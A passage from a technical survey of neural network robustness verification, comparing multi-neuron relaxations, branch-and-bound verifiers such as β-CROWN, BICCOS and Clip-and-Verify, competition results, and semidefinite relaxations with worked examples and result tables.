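*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) processes each group faster. Like k-ReLU, it splits the region of possible inputs, but it then adds the outputs one at a time and merges two parts at each step. It also replaces the exact convex hull with an approximation that still contains every reachable point and can be computed in polynomial time. The speedup allows up to 100 times as many groups. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified more images than earlier work, with gains of up to 14%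 on ReLU networks, up to 30% on sigmoid networks and up to 34% on tanh networks.

By default, PRIMA divides a layer into sets of 70 neurons and picks groups of three so that any two groups share at most one neuron. This limits a full set to at most 805 groups out of 54,740 possible triples. Neither kPoly nor PRIMA first solves the LP to see which inequalities its solution violates. The numbers in their constraints depend on the image, but neither method uses where the current bound is loose to choose the groups.

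Constraining a group of neurons jointly helps only if their inputs depend on each other. Suppose one ReLU receives x₁ − 0.5 and another receives x₂ − 0.5, with x₁ and x₂ free to vary independently. The possible pairs of inputs then fill a rectangle, and the convex hull for the pair gives the same constraints as the two separate triangles. A group can also be redundant because constraints from other groups already imply its own.

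In *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, Tang, Zheng and Liu tried to skip redundant groups without computing their convex hulls. Their tool, FaGMR, estimates the volume of each hull from the ranges of the neurons and the volume of the input region. They assume that a smaller hull is a tighter relaxation, so FaGMR gives priority to groups with small volumes. Volume is only a rough guide, because a neuron with a narrow range produces a small hull even if the neuron is unrelated to the others in its group.

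Compared with PRIMA's default settings, FaGMR took 11.2% less time on average and settled at least as many queries on every network. The biggest saving was on a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 11,364 neurons, where the average number of groups fell from about 7,000 to 1,100 and the time from 408 to 199 seconds. Both tools settled 158 of 161 queries on this network, so most of PRIMA's groups made no difference to the verdicts. Using every possible group was often worse in practice, because the verifier sometimes ran out of memory.

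The counts measure more than certified robustness. On the 9 × 100 MNIST network at ε = 0.026, Tang and colleagues list 911 of 947 queries as verified, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues had found adversarial examples for all but 820 of the images on what appears to be the same network. The 911 presumably include queries that the tools settled by finding a counterexample.

### Joint constraints for a few selected neurons

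*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Ido Shmuel and Guy Katz, May 2026) describes a method that uses the network's output to decide where joint constraints are worth computing. Shmuel and Katz added it to Marabou, a complete verifier that splits queries into cases.

The method adapts a heuristic that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. It scores each unstable neuron by fixing it to each of its linear pieces in turn, estimating how widely the network's output could still vary, and averaging the estimates. It then selects the layer with the highest total score and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in that layer. The reasoning is that a neuron is worth splitting when its separate relaxation is too loose, so a joint constraint may help there too.

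The new inequalities limit sums and differences of the selected neurons' relaxation errors. The coefficients can only be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4 combinations for two neurons and 20 for three. For each combination, the method computes the smallest constant it can prove valid. It then tightens the constant by fixing the selected neurons to each combination of their linear pieces and keeping the weakest result. Finally, it solves linear programs with the new inequalities to tighten the intervals of neurons throughout the network, and repeats the process up to ten times.

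On a small example network, DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which does not prove that the output is never negative. Joint constraints on two neurons raise the lower bound to 0.1, which proves it. Constraints on neurons in both hidden layers give the same bounds but take more work.

Shmuel and Katz compared three versions of Marabou on 344 queries about six MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. The versions differed only in how they computed the initial bounds:

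| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time for solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

With selected joint constraints, Marabou solved 49% more queries than with DeepPoly alone, and its average time was 17% lower. Each version's average includes only the queries it solved, so the two averages cover different sets. The original Marabou was faster on many easy queries, because DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough and the extra constraints only added work.

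The improvement was also uneven. Of the 99 additional queries, 65 came from a single network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to 0. On a network that combines ReLU, sign and maximum activations, both versions solved 18 of 36. On one network, the version that adds constraints for nearly all neurons did best, solving all 36 queries while the selective version solved 29. Stronger constraints can therefore still help when there is enough time to compute them. The experiment did not include faster verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, so it shows an improvement to Marabou but not over the best tools.

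### What each method fixes in advance

These methods all adapt part of the constraint set to the query, but their designers still fix the form of the inequalities and usually how many the verifier may add.

| Method | Chosen for each query | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| OptC2V | Which inequality to add for each neuron | The single-ReLU family, one cut per neuron per round, three rounds |
| FastC2V | Which upper bound to use for each neuron | The same family, one upper bound per neuron, one replacement pass |
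| Active set | Which inequalities receive a penalty weight | The same family, two additions per neuron every 450 steps, all intervals inside the network |
| kPoly | The numbers in the joint constraints | Groups of up to three within sets of at most five neurons |
| PRIMA | The numbers in the joint constraints | Groups of three within sets of 70 neurons, sharing at most one neuron |
| FaGMR | Which groups to use | Groups of three, selection by estimated volume |
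| Partial multi-neuron relaxation | Which neurons to combine | Two or three neurons from one layer per round, coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, use only before the search begins |

Some of these limits are easy to relax. OptC2V computes all its bounds in full even if an early one already proves robustness. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that managing the cuts more carefully could save time. PRIMA's grouping limits made no difference on a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, because so few neurons were unstable that the default settings took as long as using every group.

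The form of the inequalities is a more basic limit. Once the current solution satisfies every inequality in a family, further rounds cannot lower L, even if the input is robust. Larger groups would capture more relations between neurons, but Mao and colleagues proved that joint constraints spanning a fixed number of layers remain inexact on some networks, however large the groups are.

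## Splitting the problem and learning constraints from the branches

The inequalities in the previous section hold for every input in the perturbation set. A verifier can often prove more by dividing the query into cases, because it can then use constraints that hold in only one case. Branch and bound does this with one unstable neuron at a time. If z is the neuron's input, it adds the constraint z ≥ 0 in one branch, where the output equals z, and z ≤ 0 in the other, where the output equals 0. Neither branch needs a triangle relaxation for this neuron, so the neuron's relaxation error disappears.

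Take f = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) again, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and a right class that always scores 1.2. The triangle bounds f by 1.5. Now split on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, so f = x₁, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs 0, so f = x₂, which is at most 1.

Both branches give the exact bound of 1. L is therefore −0.2 in each, and the verifier certifies the input.

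One split also settles the example on which every single-ReLU cut failed. In that example, r = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the margin is r − s − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.2. In the first branch, r equals x₁ − x₂, so the margin is −s − 0.2, which is at most −0.2 because s is never negative. In the second branch, r is 0, so the margin is x₂ − x₁ − s − 0.2, which is also at most −0.2 because the triangle relaxation requires s ≥ x₂ − x₁.

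### Completeness and the exponential worst case

A larger network usually needs many splits. The search runs as follows:

1. Bound the margin over the whole perturbation set.
2. If the bound is not below zero, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem in two.
3. Bound both subproblems. Discard any subproblem whose bound is below zero, since it contains no adversarial example.
4. Keep splitting the others until none are left, a real adversarial example turns up, or time runs out.

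The search is complete. Each split leaves one fewer unstable neuron, so every branch eventually ends. Once every neuron in a branch is on a known linear piece, the network is linear there and an LP finds the exact maximum. If this maximum is above zero, the LP's solution is an actual adversarial example.

Splitting on n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ final subproblems, which is about a million for 20 neurons. Image classifiers can have hundreds of unstable neurons. The search is practical only because most branches end early. Tighter bounds end them earlier, and every neuron that becomes stable halves the maximum number of subproblems.

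A verifier can split the range of an input instead of splitting a neuron. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five. It is impractical for a CIFAR-10 image, because halving the range of each of its 3,072 pixel values once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### Carrying a split through bound propagation

Solving an LP for each of thousands of subproblems takes too long, so most verifiers use bound propagation. Plain bound propagation uses only part of the information from a split. It replaces the neuron's relaxation with the correct linear piece but still computes bounds over all the inputs, not just those in the branch.

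The toy network from the first section shows the problem. Its margin is max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) − 0.6, with x between −1 and 1. In the branch where 2x − 1 ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs 2x − 1. The triangle relaxation bounds the first ReLU's output by (x + 1)/2, so the margin is at most 0.9 − 1.5x. Over the whole interval, this bound reaches 2.4 at x = −1, which is outside the branch. That is far worse than the bound of 0.15 without any split.

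β-CROWN (2021) solves this with a penalty weight β for each split neuron. In this branch, 2x − 1 is never negative, so adding β(2x − 1) to the expression for any β ≥ 0 still gives a valid upper bound. With β = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.15, the best possible while the first ReLU keeps its triangle.

In a deep network, β-CROWN substitutes backward to the split neuron's layer, adds the penalty there, and then continues substituting back to the input. It uses gradient steps to adjust all the penalty weights and the slopes of the lower bounds together. Like the active-set solver, it can stop after any step. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, used 20 steps per bound on some of their benchmarks. The calculation needs no LP solver, and a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once.

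### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

GCP-CROWN (2022) extends the same idea to arbitrary cutting planes by giving each cut its own penalty weight. A cut can involve the inputs and outputs of neurons in any layer, as well as the switches from the exact encoding, where a = 1 means a neuron is active and a = 0 means it is inactive.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from an integer-programming solver, which generates them as a normal part of working on the exact encoding. GCP-CROWN then applies them in bound propagation on a graphics processor, where branch and bound runs much faster.

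Zhou and colleagues reran both methods with a limit of 200 seconds per query. On CNN-A-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, GCP-CROWN used about 350 cuts per query. The average number of subproblems fell from 63,800 with β-CROWN to 28,600, and verified accuracy rose from 45.5% to 48.5%. Attacks put the upper limit on verified accuracy at 50%.

GCP-CROWN's weakness is its solver, which becomes too slow as networks grow. On larger networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the solver returned no cuts before the time limit. GCP-CROWN certified 119 CIFAR-100 queries, the same number as β-CROWN, and 134 TinyImageNet queries, one fewer than β-CROWN.

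### Constraints from certified branches

BICCOS, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced, gets cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier certifies the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. No adversarial example can have a₁ = 0 and a₃ = 0, so the search for one can add

a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

Since each switch is 0 or 1, this excludes only the combination that the verifier has already certified. In general, the sum of the switches for the branch's active neurons, minus the sum for its inactive neurons, must be at most the number of active neurons minus one. For example, if neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive in the branch, the cut is a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.

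Unlike the cuts in the previous section, the real network can violate these, since an input may well make neurons 1 and 3 inactive. The cut is still safe for certification because the verifier has already proved that the margin is below zero for all such inputs. But the new bound covers only the remaining inputs, so it may be lower than the true worst-case margin l*.

The cut can help even in subproblems that have not split on either neuron, because the relaxation allows fractional switches. Suppose both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, and consider a point where neuron 1 receives −0.5 and neuron 3 receives 0.2. The triangles allow outputs of 0.25 and 0.6, but only with a₁ = 0.25 and a₃ = 0.6. These switches add up to 0.85, which violates the cut. With the cut, the two outputs can add up to at most 0.7 instead of 0.85. (The real outputs add up to 0.2.)

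Within the tree that produced it, however, the basic cut is useless. Suppose the search split on neuron 1 first, and then on neuron 3 in the branch where neuron 1 was inactive. Every other subproblem has either neuron 1 or neuron 3 active, so it already satisfies the cut. BICCOS gets around this in three ways:

- It tries to shorten each cut. It drops the splits that contributed least to the bound and checks whether the branch still passes. If neuron 3 being inactive is enough by itself, the cut becomes a₃ ≥ 1, and the search can ignore every case where neuron 3 is inactive.
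- Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees that split on different neurons. A cut from one tree can remove subproblems from another. It then continues with only one of the trees.
- It explores the tree level by level instead of following one branch to the end, because branches with few splits give shorter and stronger cuts.

Zhou and colleagues compared the three methods on adversarially trained networks and on two competition benchmarks. By default, BICCOS also uses the integer solver's cuts when the network is small enough. The last three columns give the average number of subproblems.

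| Benchmark | Certified: β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS | Upper limit | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%, 70.5%, 75.5% | 76.5% | 3,145 | 5,469 | 2,858 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 48.5%, 49.0% | 50.0% | 63,810 | 28,559 | 9,903 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%, 49.0%, 54.5% | 65.0% | 18,106 | 17,310 | 12,783 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0%, 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.5% | 1,566 | 18,271 | 10,060 |
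| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 59.5%, 62.5% | 84.0% | 1,886 | 1,884 | 1,216 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5%, 67.0%, 70.0% | 78.5% | 907 | 809 | 874 |

On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS needed on average 84% fewer subproblems than β-CROWN. With only the cuts from its own branches, and without the extra trees, the reduction was 71%. On CNN-A-Mix-4, the average number of subproblems rose. These averages appear to cover only the queries that each method certified by branching, so a method that also certifies harder queries can have a higher average.

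Growing several trees takes BICCOS an extra 2 to 10 seconds per query, and shortening the cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds on hard queries. BICCOS may therefore do worse than a plain search when the time limit is very short.

### Shrinking the input region

Splitting a neuron also gives information about the other neurons. The verifier could recompute every interval in the network after each split, but this is usually too slow, so most verifiers compute the intervals once, at the start, and keep them for the whole search. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster way to update them.

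The method turns each split into a constraint on the inputs. Bound propagation has already computed a linear upper bound on z in terms of the network's inputs. In a branch where z ≥ 0, that upper bound must also be at least 0, which rules out part of the perturbation set. The verifier stores these linear bounds at the start so it can reuse them in every subproblem.

In the toy network, β-CROWN could not lower the bound below 0.15 in the branch where 2x − 1 ≥ 0. In this branch, x lies between 0.5 and 1, so the first ReLU is always active and the margin is exactly 0.4 − x, which is at most −0.1. In the other branch, x lies between −1 and 0.5. This lowers the upper edge of the first triangle from (x + 1)/2 to (x + 1)/3, and the bound is again −0.1. Updating the intervals therefore certifies both branches without another split.

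With more inputs, the verifier can use the constraints in two ways. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a split implies that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. The first way, *relaxed clipping*, shrinks the box around the allowed inputs. Since neither input can be negative, both must be at most 0.5. A simple formula gives the new limits, and the verifier then updates all the intervals over the smaller box. For a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂, the upper limit falls from 2 to 1.

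*Complete clipping* applies the constraint itself to each neuron's interval, which gives the correct limit of 0.5. For one constraint, the verifier finds the best value of a single penalty weight, which it can do exactly by sorting the inputs, as in the previous section's example of buying from the cheapest sellers. For several constraints, it optimises one weight at a time. In a comparison, this was about 880 times faster than the LP solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations, and similarly accurate. Complete clipping works neuron by neuron, so the verifier can apply it only to the neurons that seem most important.

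When a verifier splits the inputs, it can also clip away the parts of a box that it has already certified. If the linear bound on the margin is below zero in one part of the box, only the rest needs further work. Zhou and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks with few inputs or simple input ranges: lsnc, which concerns the stability of neural controllers; ACAS Xu; and nn4sys, which contains networks for databases and video streaming.

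| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With relaxed clipping | With complete clipping | Time: relaxed, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc. On nn4sys, it removed only slightly more than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long, so fewer subproblems do not always mean a faster proof. Clipping made the biggest difference on a harder control problem, proving that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Without clipping, the verifier was still running after three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping.

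On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, clipping increased the number of certified queries with both β-CROWN and BICCOS:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 residual networks | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
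| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

The improvement is less clear on CNN-B-Adv, where BICCOS certified 51.5% of images with clipping and 51.0% without it. The earlier BICCOS paper reported 54.5% on the same network, using a configuration that automatically chose between types of cut. The choice of cuts may matter more than clipping for this network.

### Choosing which neuron to split

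The order of the splits can matter as much as the bounds. In the toy network, splitting on the first ReLU is enough even without clipping, with bounds of −0.1 where x ≥ 0 and −0.6 where x ≤ 0. Splitting on the second ReLU doubles the work but leaves the bound at 0.15 in both branches.

Verifiers usually estimate the value of a split with a quick score based on the neuron's interval and its effect on the output. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard method in α,β-CROWN, uses such a score to select a few candidates, tries splitting on each, and picks the one that gives the best bounds. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried two splits in a row. This takes a lot of computation, so they did it only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems.

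In Marabou, the method gives priority to splits that make many other neurons stable in both branches, because an uneven split leaves one branch almost as hard as the original problem. If a split stabilises a neurons in one branch and b in the other, its score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilises five neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8.

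The trial splits can also produce new constraints. If a neuron's input is at least 0 in both branches of a trial split, it is at least 0 throughout the current subproblem, so the neuron is stable there. Marabou can keep this fact even if it then splits on a different neuron. On nn4sys, using these facts cut the average time from 148 to 115 seconds. Davis and colleagues left this step out of α,β-CROWN, calling it unsound there because that tool's bounds can get looser when an interval gets tighter. But a looser bound is still valid, so the drawback seems to be that the step may not help.

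The benefits of lookahead varied widely. On one Marabou benchmark, it raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47, but this gain depended heavily on the depth setting. Changing the depth from 5 to 4 or 6 lowered the number to 36. On the MNIST networks, the change ranged from three fewer solved queries to eleven more. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead made the search about 15% to 24% faster on queries that needed branching, but raised the number of solved queries only from 617 to 619 out of 1,072.

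### Where complete verifiers stand

The annual verification competition gives the broadest comparison of these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

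| Tool | Score | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 |

α,β-CROWN includes β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and, since 2025, Clip-and-Verify. NeuralSAT also learns from certified branches, with a technique from logic solvers that records which combinations of active and inactive neurons it has ruled out. According to the BICCOS paper, such records can prevent repeated work but do not efficiently tighten the bounds of subproblems that have not split on those neurons. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, the combination that also led the 2026 competition.

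On 13 of the 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN left 99 of 2,417 queries unsolved, or about 4%. This figure is low partly because almost half of the queries come from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 0 |
| nn4sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 0 |
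| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | 180 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 71 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify, since α,β-CROWN solved every query on nn4sys, where some networks have 37 million parameters. Image classifiers have many more inputs that can vary at once. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out images that a simple CROWN bound can certify, so its 36% failure rate applies to hard queries rather than typical images.

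At least 19 of the answers behind NNV's apparently much better result on CIFAR-100 conflict with counterexamples. NNV reported 190 of the 200 queries as robust, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200. NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicts. In a second scoring that allowed for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and α,β-CROWN had the top score on every benchmark.

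An unsolved query is a false negative only if the input is robust. In the tests of clipping, the best configuration certified 131 of the CIFAR-100 queries, and at most 168 could be robust, because attacks succeeded on the rest. Up to 37 robust inputs may therefore have remained undecided, even though the verifier is complete. On CNN-B-Adv, up to 10.5% of the images may likewise be robust but were still undecided after BICCOS ran for 200 seconds on each.

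A longer time limit can settle some of these queries, whereas it can't help a fixed relaxation that has already reached its best bound. But if every open branch needs ten more levels of splits, the work grows about a thousandfold. Davis and colleagues allowed 450 seconds per query on CNN-B-Adv and solved 93 of 200 queries with FSB, while BICCOS had certified 109 of 200 in 200 seconds. The hardware and settings differed, but on this network better constraints seem to have helped more than extra time.

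## Semidefinite constraints and the cost of leaving some out

The constraints so far have all been linear in the values of the inputs and neurons. A semidefinite verifier also constrains products of these values, which lets it start from an exact description of the ReLU. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the version that most later work builds on.

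### From a ReLU to a matrix

A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies three conditions:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y(y − z) = 0

The third forces y to equal either 0 or z, and the first two pick the larger. Only the third is nonlinear. To make it linear, the verifier collects 1, z, y and all their products in a matrix P:

| | 1 | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | z | y |
| **z** | z | z² | zy |
| **y** | y | zy | y² |

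It then treats every entry as a separate variable. If P[zy] is the entry that stands for zy, the third condition becomes the linear equation P[y²] = P[zy].

For a whole network, the matrix covers every input and every ReLU output. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so it needs no row of its own. The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues contains:

- the linear conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each ReLU, whose removal caused the false negative on the image of an 8 described earlier
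- the equation P[y²] = P[zy] for each ReLU
- the limit P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu for each value x that enters a layer and lies between l and u, which is (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 multiplied out
- a 1 in the top left corner, and the requirement that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀPv ≥ 0 for every vector v

In a real run of the network, every entry of P equals the product it stands for, and P has rank one. Requiring P to have rank one would keep the problem exact but non-convex. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the relaxation as the exact problem without this rank constraint.

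The matrix can be read as a table of averages. Given several runs, each with a probability, P[x] is the average of x and P[xy] is the average of xy. Such a table is always positive semidefinite, and every positive semidefinite P with a 1 in the corner is such a table. The relaxation therefore requires the constraints to hold only on average, so individual runs may violate them.

For the earlier example, f = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between 0 and 1, the semidefinite bound is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. The triangle bound is 1.5, and the true maximum is 1. Two equally likely runs, with inputs (1.21, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.21), attain the semidefinite bound. The ReLU is computed correctly in both, giving f = 1.21 each time. An input of 1.21 is out of range, but x(1 − x) is −0.25 at 1.21 and 0.25 at 0.5, so the average is 0, which satisfies the limit. If the right class always scores 1.2,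 L is about 0.007, and the verifier narrowly fails to certify the input.

### What products capture

If y(y − z) averages 0, then (y − z/2)² averages P[z²]/4. The average of a quantity is never larger than the square root of its average square, so

P[y] ≤ (P[z] + √P[z²]) / 2

An output can therefore be much larger than its true value only if P[z²] is large, and the matrix links the squares of different neurons.

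Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two ReLUs that receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. The true maximum of the sum of the outputs is 2. The triangles treat the ReLUs separately and allow each an output of 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for a sum of 3. The squares of the two ReLU inputs add up to 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4, and P preserves this relation. By the formula above, the sum of the outputs is therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

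The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the LP can grow with the size of the network. For m ReLUs with d inputs between −1 and 1 and random weights of −1 or +1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the LP bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m and d are equal, the ratio of the LP bound to the semidefinite bound grows at least in proportion to √d. The LP allows every ReLU to output d/2 at once, even when all inputs are 0, whereas the semidefinite relaxation limits how many can have large outputs together.

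### Neither relaxation contains the other

For one ReLU with a single input, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. If z lies between −1 and 3, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75 at z = 0. The semidefinite relaxation requires P[z²] ≤ 2P[z] + 3, so at z = 0, P[z²] can be 3 and the output can reach √3/2, or about 0.87. In general, the semidefinite upper limit is a curve that meets the ReLU's graph at both ends of the interval and lies above the triangle's straight edge in between, unless the interval is symmetric around 0, in which case the two coincide.

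Therefore, neither the triangle's feasible set nor the semidefinite one contains the other. On larger networks, neither relaxation always gives the tighter bound, and the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues is sometimes looser than the LP. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, by Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, adds the triangle's upper edge to the semidefinite constraints. With the same intervals, the combined relaxation is never looser than either one alone.

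### Results on three MNIST networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their relaxation on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1. None of the three networks had been trained for it. The first two have one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50. Restated as accuracies, the results are:

| Training | LP with triangles | Semidefinite | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
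| Bound on the network's gradient | 3% | 80% | 85% |
| LP-based bound | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| PGD attacks | 0% | 82% | 91% |

On the first network, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every ReLU input, so no relaxation that treats each neuron separately could have verified more than 3%. Such relaxations underestimate its robust accuracy by at least 77 points. On the third network, both methods used intervals from interval arithmetic, and tighter intervals might have improved the LP's result. Even on the network trained to suit the LP, the semidefinite bound certified more images.

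The images that the semidefinite verifier left undecided mostly had small margins. After a PGD attack, the right class led by an average of 1.2 on these images and by 4.5 on the certified ones, so some of the undecided images may not be robust.

Each image took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the LP. Without the limits on P[x²] in the hidden layers, the relaxation still gives a finite bound, but it left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

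### Which constraints matter most

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) worked out which constraints would make such a matrix exact. It split each neuron into a positive part y and a negative part n = y − z. Both parts are at least 0 and their product is 0. The matrix has rows for these parts and for the slack variables that turn inequalities into equations.

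The exact formulation requires every number in every imagined run to be at least 0. If yn is never negative and averages 0, it must be 0 in each run, so each run obeys the ReLU. A matrix of average products from such runs is called completely positive. The problem is convex but still NP-hard, because even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

The doubly non-negative relaxation is a tractable substitute that requires only that P is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Individual runs can again contain negative numbers, so yn could be 0.25 in one run and −0.25 in another.

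The formulation also includes the square of every linear equation. If a quantity averages b and its square averages b², it has no variance, so it equals b in every run. Without the squared equation, the runs only need to match the network's weights on average.

Brown and colleagues measured the importance of these constraints by removing one kind at a time from the doubly non-negative relaxation. They used 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and compared each bound with the exact minimum from an integer-programming solver:

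| Removed constraints | Relative error of the bound |
|---|---|
| Linear constraints on the inputs | Smallest increase, with some bounds still exact |
| Squares of the network's equations | 63 to 40,000 |
| Non-negative entries of P | 243 to 51,000 |

An error of 63 means the bound differs from the true minimum by 63 times the minimum's magnitude, so it is useless for verification. A true minimum close to zero can partly explain very large relative errors, but even the smallest error in the last two rows is enormous.

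These figures do not measure the error of earlier semidefinite verifiers. Brown and colleagues classify the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues as lacking both non-negative entries and squared network equations. But that relaxation has no separate variable for z or n. It writes z as a weighted sum, so the equation for z holds in every run without being squared. It also limits P[x²], which the stripped-down versions do not. On the same 100 networks, its errors were far smaller than those in the last two rows, though it was never exact. The relaxation of Batten and colleagues was sometimes exact, and the full doubly non-negative relaxation often was. Both earlier relaxations had median errors orders of magnitude larger than the full one's.

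### Multiplying linear constraints

A verifier can recover part of the missing information by multiplying two linear constraints. In the running example, 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both at least 0, so their product is too. In terms of P, this reads

1 − P[x₁] − P[x₂] + P[x₁x₂] ≥ 0

which is linear. The two runs that gave 1.21 violate it, because (1 − 1.21)(1 − 0.5) is about −0.10 in each. Adding this one inequality lowers the bound on f to 1.125. L falls from 0.007 to −0.075, and the verifier certifies the input.

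There are too many such products to add them all. A layer of 100 unstable neurons has 300 triangle inequalities, which form 44,850 pairs. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) therefore adds products incrementally. It also formulates the problem layer by layer, so that the solver does not have to handle one matrix for the whole network. The share of certified cases rose from 35% to 70% on MNIST networks with about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% on networks with about 10,000 neurons.

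Some products add nothing. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that the relaxation already implies the product of y − z ≥ 0 with itself, because, in terms of averages, an average of squares is never negative. They concluded that multiplying constraints would only take more time, but their proof covers products of the two linear ReLU conditions for the same neuron, not products for two different inputs, such as the one that certified the example. Brown and colleagues proved that all pairwise products become redundant once a relaxation has non-negative entries and squared equations for the constraints involved, so the products partly substitute for the non-negativity constraints and squared equations.

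Ma and Sojoudi proposed a different remedy. A positive semidefinite P guarantees that P[x²] ≥ P[x]², but the exact problem requires equality. The missing condition, P[x²] ≤ P[x]², is not convex, so they approximate it by splitting the range of a quantity into pieces. If x lies between −1 and 1 and P[x] = 0, the usual limit allows P[x²] to be as large as 1. Splitting the range at 0 gives the limits P[x²] ≤ −P[x] on the left and P[x²] ≤ P[x] on the right, and both force P[x²] to be 0. More pieces make the approximation tighter.

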